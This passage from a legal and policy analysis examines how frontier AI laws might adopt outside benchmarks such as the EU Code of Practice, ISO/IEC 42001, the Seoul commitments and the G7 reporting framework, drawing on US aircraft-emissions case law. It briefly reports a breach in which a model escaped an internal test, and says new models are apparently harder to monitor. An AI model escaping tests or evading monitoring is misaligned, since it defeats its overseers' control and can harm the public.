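The other exception exempts a model from the Code's commitment on security against theft if it is less capable than at least one model that anybody can download. This makes sense for the individual model, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. However, it also lets one company's decision lower the standard for everyone else, even though a standard that tracks the state of the art would normally rise over time. If a developer outside the Code released a very capable model for download, signatories could stop applying the Code's security measures to all their less capable models.

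### Does the Code force technology?

EU law mostly ties the standard to existing technology. Developers must keep up with the best available methods as those methods improve, but they do not have to invent a missing one by a set date. This varies between parts of the Code.

| Part of the developer's work | What the Code requires | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, evaluations and risk estimates | State-of-the-art methods | Tracks technology; can force the adoption of methods no developer yet uses |
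| Safety mitigations | "Appropriate" measures, robust enough against attack | Tracks technology, with room for argument |
| Security | Listed measures, or others that achieve the same objectives | Mostly follows technology |
| Decision to release | Risks acceptable under criteria the developer writes and justifies | Could force technology if the criteria are strict |

The Code's evaluation duty can force companies to adopt new methods when research is ahead of industry practice. This is a mild form of technology-forcing, because the method already exists and has been shown to work.

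The security measures are more familiar and include multi-factor authentication, encryption and background checks. Each developer sets its own security goal, but the goal must cover attacks by groups outside government. The Code describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million and existing attack infrastructure. An ordinary company might struggle to withstand such an attack, but security teams already know how to use the listed measures.

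The release decision could do the most to force new safeguards. Signatories promise to proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. If no existing safeguard reduces the risk enough, the company must find a new safeguard or hold the model back. This requirement is weakened because the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must justify them to the AI Office, which makes careless criteria riskier for the company, but the Code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe and requires no particular test result.

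Companies had already described many of the practices in the Code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, found relevant passages in at least five companies' documents for most of the measures it examined. This suggests that the Code largely turned existing types of practice into commitments. It does not prove that companies carried out these practices well, and the dangerous-capability tests mentioned in their documents may fall short of the state of the art.

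AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) nevertheless argues that the Code gives developers a powerful incentive to adopt safer practices. Both assessments could be right, because a company that already ran such tests might now have to run them better, for every new model, and explain the results to a regulator that can fine it. The gain would come from more thorough and reliable practice, with little change in the types of techniques used.

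### Late standards and the Omnibus

Harmonised standards should eventually replace codes like this one. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the main European standards bodies, to write standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline.

That request concerned high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run critical infrastructure. It did not cover frontier models, because the Commission issued it before the EU had agreed the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Frontier developers would therefore have relied on the Code even if the standards had been delivered on time. The Code allows signatories to use international standards where these cover its provisions.

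The delay eventually changed the law. In late 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would postpone the high-risk rules. According to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the aim was to have standards and guidelines in place before companies had to comply. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* describes the original deadline as unrealistic for many businesses without finished standards and guidance.

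The final Omnibus postponed the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. It also banned, from December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) sets out these dates. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026; the Omnibus did not postpone it.

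Adopting outside benchmarks carries a practical risk of delay. If developers need a standard to comply and it is late, legislators may have to postpone the law or enforce it without the promised guidance. Frontier developers had less reason to ask for a delay because they had a usable code. The code was also late, but only by about ten weeks, and appointed experts could finish it faster than standards committees that work by consensus among national members.

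### Who signed, and who did not

By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta declined to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories. These companies must still obey the Act if they offer models it covers in the EU.

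Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were likely to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta refused to sign and kept the right to comply in another way, so the American administration overstated its case when it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Companies are still under pressure to sign, because one that refuses must design its own method of compliance without knowing whether the Commission will accept it.

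### Enforcement since August 2026

According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would clearly allow this only in an emergency.

So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests sent in late August. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

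The Commission's tone hardened after the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents at Anthropic. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers needed to get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

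On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that officials had sometimes learned of incidents from the press. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

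The companies may dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the Hugging Face breach began during an internal test. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules do not govern testing, but argues that they apply once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. Article 55 gives the Commission some support, since its duty to mitigate covers risks that stem from a model's development. But if the Act applied only after an escape, it could not require the precautions that might have prevented one.

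By mid-October the Commission had found no infringement and imposed no penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, and the November coverage describes only further questions. Nobody therefore knows how strictly the Commission will read "state of the art" or "acceptable". In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups urge the Commission to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend heavily on companies' own reports.

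### Private standards as public law

If the EU adopts a harmonised standard for frontier models, a private body will have written a text with considerable legal force. The EU Court of Justice has addressed this arrangement in two main cases. Their reasoning should apply to frontier models because both cases concerned harmonised standards, although neither involved AI.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder sued a supplier over crushed rock that had swelled beneath a building in Dublin and cracked it. The dispute depended partly on a European standard for such rock. The Court held that it could interpret the standard because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, even though a private organisation wrote it and firms need not follow it. The Court stressed that the Commission had requested the standard and supervised its drafting, and that it had to implement requirements already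 set in legislation.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit groups asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court ruled for the groups, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because people need to be able to read the rules that determine their rights and duties.

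These rulings do not settle the status of the Code of Practice. No standards body wrote it, it creates no presumption of conformity, and anyone can already read it for free.

Critics object that standards bodies make policy choices in private. If a committee set how often a filter may fail to block a request for help with a weapon, it would be deciding how much danger the public must accept, even if the number appeared in a technical annex. Large companies can also afford to send experts to years of meetings, while small charities and universities often cannot. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the work on AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

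Defenders reply that elected legislators set the goals and engineers only work out how to meet them. The Commission can refuse to publish the reference of a poor standard, and the standard then creates no presumption of conformity. The Court can interpret a finished standard, and a company that dislikes the standard can comply with the law in another way. Legislators also lack the expertise to write detailed test methods and could not revise them often enough.

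That reply is persuasive when the law states a clear goal. It is much weaker for Article 55, which requires developers to mitigate systemic risks without setting an acceptable level of risk. Whoever wrote a standard under that article would have to choose the level or leave the choice to each developer. Under *Public.Resource.Org*, the public could read the standard, but not the arguments and compromises behind it. The EU could answer much of the objection by setting the level in legislation and asking the standards bodies only for ways to measure and achieve it.

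## Which international benchmarks could a law adopt?

The FRONTIER Act would make developers explain how they incorporate widely accepted international practice, but it does not name those practices. The candidates at the end of 2026 are voluntary texts from standards organisations, a 2024 summit, the G7, a network of government institutes and an industry association. They cover how a company manages AI, how it tests models and what it publishes, but none sets a common limit on how dangerous a frontier model may be.

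### The ISO/IEC standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write standards through committees of national standards bodies. ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology* (2023), is a management-system standard, which means it sets requirements for how an organisation makes, records and reviews its decisions about AI. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can follow it, whether it is a frontier developer or a dentist with a scheduling tool.

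Its companion, ISO/IEC 23894, gives guidance on managing AI risk, including how to decide how much risk to accept. It sets no requirements, so a company cannot breach it.

A company can pay an outside body to certify that it meets ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC (2025) added rules for those bodies, including how to plan an audit and how long it should take. The certificate shows that the company has a system for managing AI risk and uses it. The company's models can still be dangerous, because the company decides how much risk the system allows.

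### A dangerous model with a certificate

Suppose a company sells access to a chatbot that can substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the company wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

Clause 4.3 requires the company to decide for itself what its management system covers, after considering its circumstances and what customers, regulators and others require of it. The company includes the chatbot and leaves out the unreleased models that its researchers use. That omission could matter a great deal, since the Hugging Face breach began with an unreleased model.

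Under clause 6.1.1, the company writes its own criteria for separating acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, since the standard does not supply any. The company decides that a misuse risk is acceptable if its chatbot adds little to what people can already get from rival products.

Clause 6.1.2 requires a risk assessment. The staff consider the consequences for the company, individuals and society, estimate the likelihood where they can, and compare the result with the company's criteria. They find that two rival chatbots would help an attacker about as much as the company's own, so they judge the risk acceptable.

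Clause 6.1.3 covers safeguards, which the standard calls controls. The company compares its controls with a reference list in an annex and considers whether it needs others. It must justify each control it includes or excludes, and it may exclude a control because the risk assessment did not find it necessary. The company therefore omits an expensive filter for biology questions. Its managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

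Clause 6.1.4 also requires the company to assess the chatbot's effects on people and society, including those of foreseeable misuse. The company has to write down that someone might use the chatbot to build a weapon, but it doesn't have to reach any particular conclusion about that risk.

Clauses 9 and 10 require the company to conduct internal audits and management reviews, and to correct any failure to meet a requirement. The outside auditor finds that the company has complete records and follows its own rules, and issues the certificate even though the chatbot is as dangerous as it was before.

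A good auditor might still object. The assessment process must be able to produce consistent and valid results, so the company could lose its certificate for careless testing. Its AI policy must also include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. If a statute banned the release of such a chatbot, the company would have to build that ban into its management system, but the statute would then be setting the level of safety. If a law instead relied on 42001 to set that level, the standard would only refer developers back to the law and to their own criteria.

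The standard would still improve some companies. A company that had never made anybody responsible for AI risk, or had never recorded its reasons for a release, would have to start doing so. A regulator investigating an accident could then find out who accepted the risk and why.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, and more companies had joined by February 2025. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has the text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework, set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and explain how it would keep its models below them. It also promised not to develop or deploy any model that it could not keep below those thresholds.

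This last promise comes closer to a limit on danger than anything in ISO/IEC 42001. It could force new safety technology, since a company without an adequate safeguard would have to invent one or stop. But the company sets the thresholds and judges whether its model has crossed them. It should take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate, and align its thresholds with international agreements that its government has joined.

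As the summit ended, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government. Shared thresholds would have made the companies' separate promises much more like a standard.

Some companies have not kept even the promise to publish a safety framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had published one and six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had promised to but had not. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither promised nor published one.

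### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 governments started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and agreed on a code of conduct with eleven actions for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has run a reporting framework for the code since February 2025. In the first version, companies answered 39 open questions on topics such as risk assessment and security, and the OECD published the answers. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD stresses that listing a company does not endorse or certify it.

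For *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), Bogen, Kerry and colleagues read all 24 first-round reports submitted by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and only one concentrated on specific models. A reader would often have struggled to tell which of two developers tested more thoroughly for weapons risks.

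The second version, which the OECD (2026) launched in May, has more structure and separate questions for model developers, application developers and companies that deploy AI. More than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, including OpenAI and Microsoft. The new structure should make reports easier to compare, but this version still sets no minimum standard for the practices companies describe.

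### The network of government institutes

Ten governments and institutions have worked together on AI testing since November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first called themselves the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that they took a new name without the word "safety" after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025.

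*Best Practice* (2026), the first guidance document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, explains to outside evaluators how to run automated evaluations, in which software grades a model's answers. It advises them to define the ability they want to measure before they choose a test, score every model the same way, and check the automated grading against human judgement on a sample. They should also adjust their prompts to draw out a model's full abilities, because a badly prompted model can look less capable than it is.

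This document is the most technically useful of the candidates, but its scope is narrow. It leaves out attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of autonomous agents, studies of how much a model helps people with a task, and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. A law that gave an expert team 1,000 hours to try to get a model's help with a biological weapon would need some of these methods. The document also excludes how to interpret results. A developer could follow it perfectly, find that its model scores 70% on a test of dangerous biology, and still not know whether that is too high for release.

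More guidance is coming. The network will next focus particularly on agents, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI). Even the agreement on automated tests is recent. In February, NIST (2026) called the outcome of the San Diego meeting a "preliminary consensus".

### The Frontier Model Forum

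Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in 2023. It publishes accounts of how developers manage severe risks. Stelling and colleagues class its 2024 analysis of company frameworks as descriptive because it set out the frameworks' common elements without scoring them. Members also exchange information through the Forum. Amazon's framework, for example, describes sharing threat patterns and responses this way.

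A law that refers to "industry-consensus best practices", as SB 53 does, could easily end up using the Forum's publications as its benchmark. The companies subject to the law would then have written the benchmark they are judged by. They may well know best which safeguards work, because they have tried them on the most capable models, but they are poorly placed to decide how much risk the public should bear.

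| Benchmark | Who is behind it | What a developer shows | Who sets the level of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | National standards bodies | A working system for managing AI risk | The developer |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | National standards bodies | Nothing; it is guidance | The developer |
| Seoul commitments | British and South Korean governments, with the companies that signed | A published framework with risk thresholds | The developer |
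| Hiroshima framework | G7 and OECD | Published answers to questions | Nobody |
| Institutes' network guidance | Ten governments and institutions | Sound methods for automated tests | Nobody |
| Frontier Model Forum publications | Leading developers | Nothing; they are descriptions and advice | Nobody |

### How developers' frameworks compare

Several laws point to industry practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers' frameworks describe similar methods, such as evaluations of dangerous capabilities and deliberate attacks on their own models. Developers differ in where they set thresholds, how often they test and what they promise to do if a model is too dangerous. Some mention deleting the model, while others mention only pausing its development.

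Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises earned higher scores than statements that the company "may consider" something. Two other researchers checked the initial scores for consistency. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

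The most useful number for a legislator is 54%, the score a company would reach if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. This gives a rough limit on how far a technology-following law could go. Requiring typical practice would leave the median company where it was, while requiring the best existing practice on every criterion could triple its score. A higher score would need commitments that no company had yet made.

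How much companies could improve by copying one another depends on the subject. On governance, which includes audits and board oversight, the best combined score was 75% and the median 20%, so they could improve a lot. On analysing risk and setting limits, the best combined score was only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate in terms that outsiders could check, and the median for measures against loss of control was 6%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that mature methods for analysing risk may not exist yet. If so, a law that demanded them would force companies to develop new technology. But some scores may be low because companies declined to promise things they know how to do.

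These grades measure written promises. A company could score well even if it set its thresholds far too high or broke its promises. xAI released its Grok 4 model without the model card it had promised. One of the graders co-wrote the proposal from which the criteria come, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Other graders have reached different results. AI Lab Watch, which counts more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave it 21%. A regulator could use the study to find gaps, but should not treat a difference of a few points between companies as meaningful.

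### Accepted practice can weaken

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, was an early model for the industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that such frameworks became a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The first version, in September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally.

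Anthropic (2026) said that it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years. The difficulties included competition and telling when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, and the new version has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The new version also added regular risk reports, a safety roadmap and provisions for outside review. Anthropic therefore gave up a restriction on its conduct but offered more information about that conduct.

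Other companies had already loosened their commitments with less explanation. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two frameworks. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders attack its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give them certain information. Google DeepMind removed a numerical example from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It also began to allow a model's release on the grounds that it would add little to the existing risk from competitors' models.

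Anthropic's argument about competition has some merit. If one developer stops and its rivals carry on, the danger may arrive anyway, and the more cautious company will have less influence over what happens next. But every developer can make the same argument, so the whole industry can lower its standards without anyone showing that less protection is enough. A law that followed accepted practice would then require less of developers too.

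Competition also makes voluntary practice a poor guide to what companies could achieve under a binding law. A company that cannot pause while its rivals are free to continue might be able to if the law stopped them all. Legislators who copy the voluntary standard may therefore keep a weakness that their own law would have removed.

### Slow standards and fast policies

International standards have the opposite problem. ISO standards usually take about three years from proposal to publication, and ISO reviews each one at least every five years. Adoption can add to the delay. CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 without changes in March 2026, 27 months after its publication, according to the European edition. The approval did not make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

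Anthropic issued four new versions of its policy over the same 27 months. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, four of them after the February rewrite. A company can correct a mistake in its policy within weeks, but it can abandon a promise just as quickly. An ISO committee can't do either that quickly, and model capabilities may change a great deal before it publishes a revision.

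A law that adopts an outside text can cite one dated edition or follow whichever edition is current. ISO/IEC 42001 allows for both methods when it refers to other standards. Suppose a law had adopted Anthropic's policy as a benchmark in 2023. A dated reference would have kept the policy's promise to pause, along with any thresholds that later proved hard to apply, while a reference to the current edition would have lost the promise in February 2026. If the law used a ratchet, which lets a standard rise but not fall, somebody would still have to decide whether a revision that drops a promise to pause and adds outside review makes the standard stronger or weaker.

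### Does a benchmark for frontier safety exist?

No international benchmark exists that a regulator could use to determine whether a model is safe enough to release. The texts either leave that decision to the developer or do not address it. Many governments are also poorly equipped to check the developer's decision. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report by mostly Chinese contributors, examined public information on 24 countries and found that most were better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation or verification. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report calls for evaluations that countries can compare and review, which suggests that there are not yet enough of them.

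Existing texts can still supply some of what a law needs besides a verdict on each model. ISO/IEC 42001 could give a regulator reliable records and named people to question. The Hiroshima questions could become a common form for company reports, so that developers wouldn't have to write a different one for every country. The network's guidance could make automated evaluations more trustworthy. The Seoul commitments already combine a threshold with a promise to stop, which is the right kind of rule, and a legislature could keep that rule but set the threshold itself.

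A law that sets its own level of safety could therefore start from these texts. They can't replace that level, because certificates and published reports can give the impression that somebody has checked whether the models are safe. Their international reach also varies. China is not a member of the institutes' network, so a law that adopted the network's methods would not necessarily match what Chinese developers do. ISO has a much wider membership, but its AI management standard is the least specific to frontier models.

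A legislature that adopted international benchmarks for a rule against helping people make biological weapons, for example, would still need to define how much help is too much. The regulator could use the network's guidance for a first round of automated tests and ISO/IEC 42001 for the developer's records. The test in which experts attack the model's safeguards would matter most, and the regulator would have to write its own method for it or choose one from current research.

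## When must a regulator force technology, and when may it adopt an outside standard?

No benchmark limits how dangerous a frontier model may be, so a regulator must either set a limit or settle for what the existing texts offer. In American law, the choice depends mainly on the statute that gives the regulator its power. A regulator must force technology if the statute requires a result that existing technology cannot deliver. If the statute only requires the regulator to issue standards, it may follow existing technology, and may copy an international standard, as long as it gives good reasons. The leading decision is the 2023 aircraft emissions case.

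### The aircraft rule

Under section 231 of the Clean Air Act, if the EPA finds that a pollutant from aircraft engines contributes to air pollution that endangers the public, it must issue emission standards for that pollutant. The EPA made this finding for greenhouse gases in 2016. ICAO adopted its first carbon dioxide standards soon afterwards, and the EPA copied them in January 2021.

The State of California's *State Petitioners' Initial Opening Brief* (2022) shows how little the EPA's rule required. ICAO considered only fuel-saving technologies in wide commercial use by 2016–17. It compared ten levels of stringency and picked levels from 3 to 8.5 for different classes of aircraft, although some planes already in service met level 10. The EPA projected that every model the rule covered would meet the limits or go out of production before they took effect. It therefore expected the rule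 to have no costs and no effect on emissions.

The EPA considered applying the same limits earlier or making them 2 to 7% stricter. According to an American Bar Association commentary, the agency accepted that the stricter limits would cut emissions slightly, but not by enough to justify departing from the international standard. The states replied that even the stricter limits would achieve nothing, because they affected only one model, which went out of production in 2021.

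### The challengers' case

Twelve states, the District of Columbia and three environmental groups sued. The environmental groups argued that section 231 required the EPA to consider feasible technology that was not yet in use. They pointed out that Congress had told the agency to study the "technological feasibility" of controlling aircraft emissions and to give manufacturers time to develop and apply new technology.

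The states argued that the rule was irrational even if the EPA had a choice. Courts can strike down a regulation as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider. The EPA had found that aircraft emissions endangered the public and then issued a rule that left those emissions unchanged.

The EPA had also passed over some obvious alternatives. New aircraft designs appear every eight to ten years and typically burn 10 to 20% less fuel than the designs they replace. California argued that the agency could have set a limit 10 to 20% stricter than ICAO's and given manufacturers eight to ten years to meet it. The agency could also have considered cleaner fuels, or operating changes such as taxiing on one engine.

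The states' best argument was that ICAO and the EPA have different jobs. ICAO's members negotiate the minimum conditions for flying into one another's airspace, so they have good reason to choose limits that even the weakest fleets can meet. The EPA's job is to protect the public from pollution. Since ICAO's standard was only a minimum, the states saw no reason for the EPA to stop there. They added that voters can hold the EPA to account through the president but have no such control over ICAO, which deliberates largely in private.

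The states also had a precedent from 2015, when another federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, rejected the EPA's use of an International Maritime Organization standard for ship discharges. The agency had not explained why it stopped at that standard when available technology might have allowed a stricter one.

### Why the EPA won

The D.C. Circuit rejected all these arguments in June 2023. Judge Neomi Rao's opinion began with how little section 231 requires. The EPA "shall, from time to time, issue" standards, but Congress did not prescribe their content or the factors the agency must weigh. The feasibility study was a single project that Congress had told the EPA to begin within 90 days of the end of 1970. The court rebuked the environmental groups for omitting that deadline when they quoted the provision. The clause about lead time implies that the EPA may require new technology, but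 does not oblige it to.

Judge Rao then compared section 231 with two other parts of the same act. Under section 112(d)(2), on hazardous air pollutants, the EPA must require the "maximum degree of reduction" achievable. Under section 202(a)(3)(A)(i), on certain motor vehicles, it must require the "greatest degree of emission reduction achievable" with available technology. Congress clearly knew how to demand the strictest feasible standard, but it did not do so for aircraft.

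The court had taken the same view of section 231 in 2007, when state and local air agencies challenged the EPA's limits on oxides of nitrogen. The EPA had tightened its limits by 16% to match ICAO's, although 94% of the engine models in production already met the new limits. In *National Association of Clean Air Agencies v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Edwards (2007) described Congress's grant of power as "both explicit and extraordinarily broad". He did not read Congress's silence about cost and safety as barring the EPA from considering them.

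The 2007 decision did not settle whether the EPA could issue a rule that did not reduce emissions. Edwards noted only that if section 231 required tighter limits, a 16% cut satisfied it. The states also pointed out that the EPA had promised further rules at that time, whereas in 2021 it said it had fully met its duty. The D.C. Circuit did not discuss either point at length in 2023, but it went further than it had in 2007 by upholding a rule that was not expected to reduce emissions.

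The court considered the charge that the EPA had acted irrationally and accepted the agency's explanation that cooperation through ICAO was the best way to reduce emissions worldwide. The EPA feared that a stricter American rule might weaken confidence in ICAO and make stricter international limits harder to agree on later. Because the court accepted this reasoning, the EPA did not have to examine exhaustively any alternatives that departed from the international standards, according to the Climate Litigation Database's summary of *California v. EPA*.

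That reasoning gives a regulator wide discretion, because once an agency makes matching an international standard its goal, any stricter alternative necessarily fails to meet that goal. The court responded that the EPA had given reasons for choosing the goal, and that judges review only whether such reasons are reasonable.

The court also rejected the claim that the EPA had unlawfully handed its power to ICAO. Without permission from Congress, an agency generally cannot let an outside body make its decisions. But ICAO had no power to make American rules. The EPA proposed the international limits as its own rule, took public comments and then adopted them.

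### How to read a statute

These decisions suggest a simple test for whether a regulator must force technology.

| Wording | Where it appears | What it means for the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| "Maximum degree of reduction" achievable | Clean Air Act, section 112(d)(2) | Must seek the strictest achievable standard |
| "Greatest degree of emission reduction achievable" | Clean Air Act, section 202(a)(3)(A)(i) | Must seek the strictest standard that available technology allows |
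| Time for "development and application" of technology | Clean Air Act, section 231(b) | May force technology |
| Regulations the official "deems appropriate" | Clean Air Act, section 231(a)(3) | May force or follow, with reasons |
| A duty to issue standards, with no level stated | Clean Air Act, section 231(a)(2)(A) | May force or follow, with reasons |

The test helps explain why the EPA lost the shipping case but won the aircraft case. The Clean Water Act, which governed the ships' discharges, requires limits that reflect the best available technology economically achievable, so the EPA had to ask whether technology could do better than the international standard. Section 231, which governed the aircraft case, has no such requirement.

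A statute can also force technology by requiring a result, even if it never mentions technology. If a statute banned the release of any model that gives expert testers substantial help with a biological weapon, the regulator could not excuse developers on the ground that nobody had a working safeguard. The regulator might still have some choice over how to measure "substantial", but could not replace the ban with a requirement to follow common practice.

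In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), a case about power plants, the Supreme Court held that an agency told to decide whether regulation was "appropriate and necessary" had to consider its cost, even though that phrase gave the agency broad power. A regulator free to choose between forcing new technology and adopting an outside standard must therefore weigh the advantages and disadvantages of each.

A duty to set standards can also depend on an earlier decision. The EPA had to regulate aircraft emissions only because it had found them dangerous. In February 2026 it withdrew its equivalent finding for motor vehicles. Singletary (2026), in *Policy Brief*, explains that aircraft fall under a separate legal framework, so the withdrawal might not automatically undo the aircraft rules. A legislature that wants a lasting duty to regulate AI could make that duty unconditional.

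### Applying the test to the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, so no court has ruled on its wording. By analogy with the aircraft cases, the Under Secretary of Commerce would have discretion under one part of the bill and much less under another.

Section 3(b), on the minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks, resembles section 231. It contains no words like "greatest" or "achievable", so the Under Secretary could copy accepted practice or demand something better.

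Section 3(f) of the bill supports this reading. It lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds that decide which models and companies the law covers. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires each threshold to be at the level "best calculated" to capture the models and companies that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. The drafters gave the Under Secretary a goal for the law's coverage, but no comparable goal for the strictness of the frameworks. A court might draw the same inference from this difference that Judge Rao drew from the Clean Air Act.

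The clause on "widely-accepted" practices, section 4(a)(2)(A), covers only one item in a framework, so it is weak support for the argument developers could make that Congress wanted frameworks to follow the industry. It would also be odd to read the words "at a minimum" in section 3(b) as a ban on asking for more.

The rules for licensing IVOs are stricter, because a verifier's plan must be "adequate to ensure" acceptable levels of risk mitigation. This standard requires a result and is not limited to what is achievable.

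Suppose a verifier proposed to check only whether a developer held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. That standard lets the developer set its own acceptable level of risk, so the certificate cannot show that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary would probably have to refuse the verifier a licence. Under section 3(c)(3), the Under Secretary must take existing best practices into account when setting minimum requirements for assessments, but may still reject a practice as too weak. This part of the bill comes closest to a duty to force technology, although a verifier's adverse finding would not itself bind the developer.

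Suppose the Under Secretary decided under section 3(b) that any framework meeting ISO/IEC 42001 was good enough, and a safety group sued. The group would probably lose if it argued that the statute required more, but it might do better by attacking the Under Secretary's reasons. The EPA could cite a treaty under which countries recognise one another's aircraft certificates, and almost 40 years of matching ICAO's standards. Frontier AI has no comparable treaty, and the ISO standard contains no common safety limit to match.

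The group would first have to show that it had a right to sue. Massachusetts could challenge the aircraft rule because rising seas threatened its coastal property. In the 2007 case, the air agencies showed that weak limits on aircraft would force them to demand larger cuts from other polluters. A group worried about a future AI catastrophe may find it harder to identify such a concrete injury. A developer could easily point to the expense of complying with a rule, so courts may hear more challenges to AI rules for being too strict than for being too weak.

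### Broad powers after two Supreme Court decisions

The 2007 aircraft decision relied on *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court case that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

This does not undo the aircraft decisions. The Supreme Court said that earlier rulings upholding particular agency actions remain precedent even if they relied on *Chevron*. The 2023 decision is even more secure, because Judge Rao relied on the plain meaning of section 231 and did not mention *Chevron*. The justices also recognised that Congress can deliberately give an agency discretion, often with words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A court must then determine the limits of that discretion and check that the agency stayed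 within them and explained its decision.

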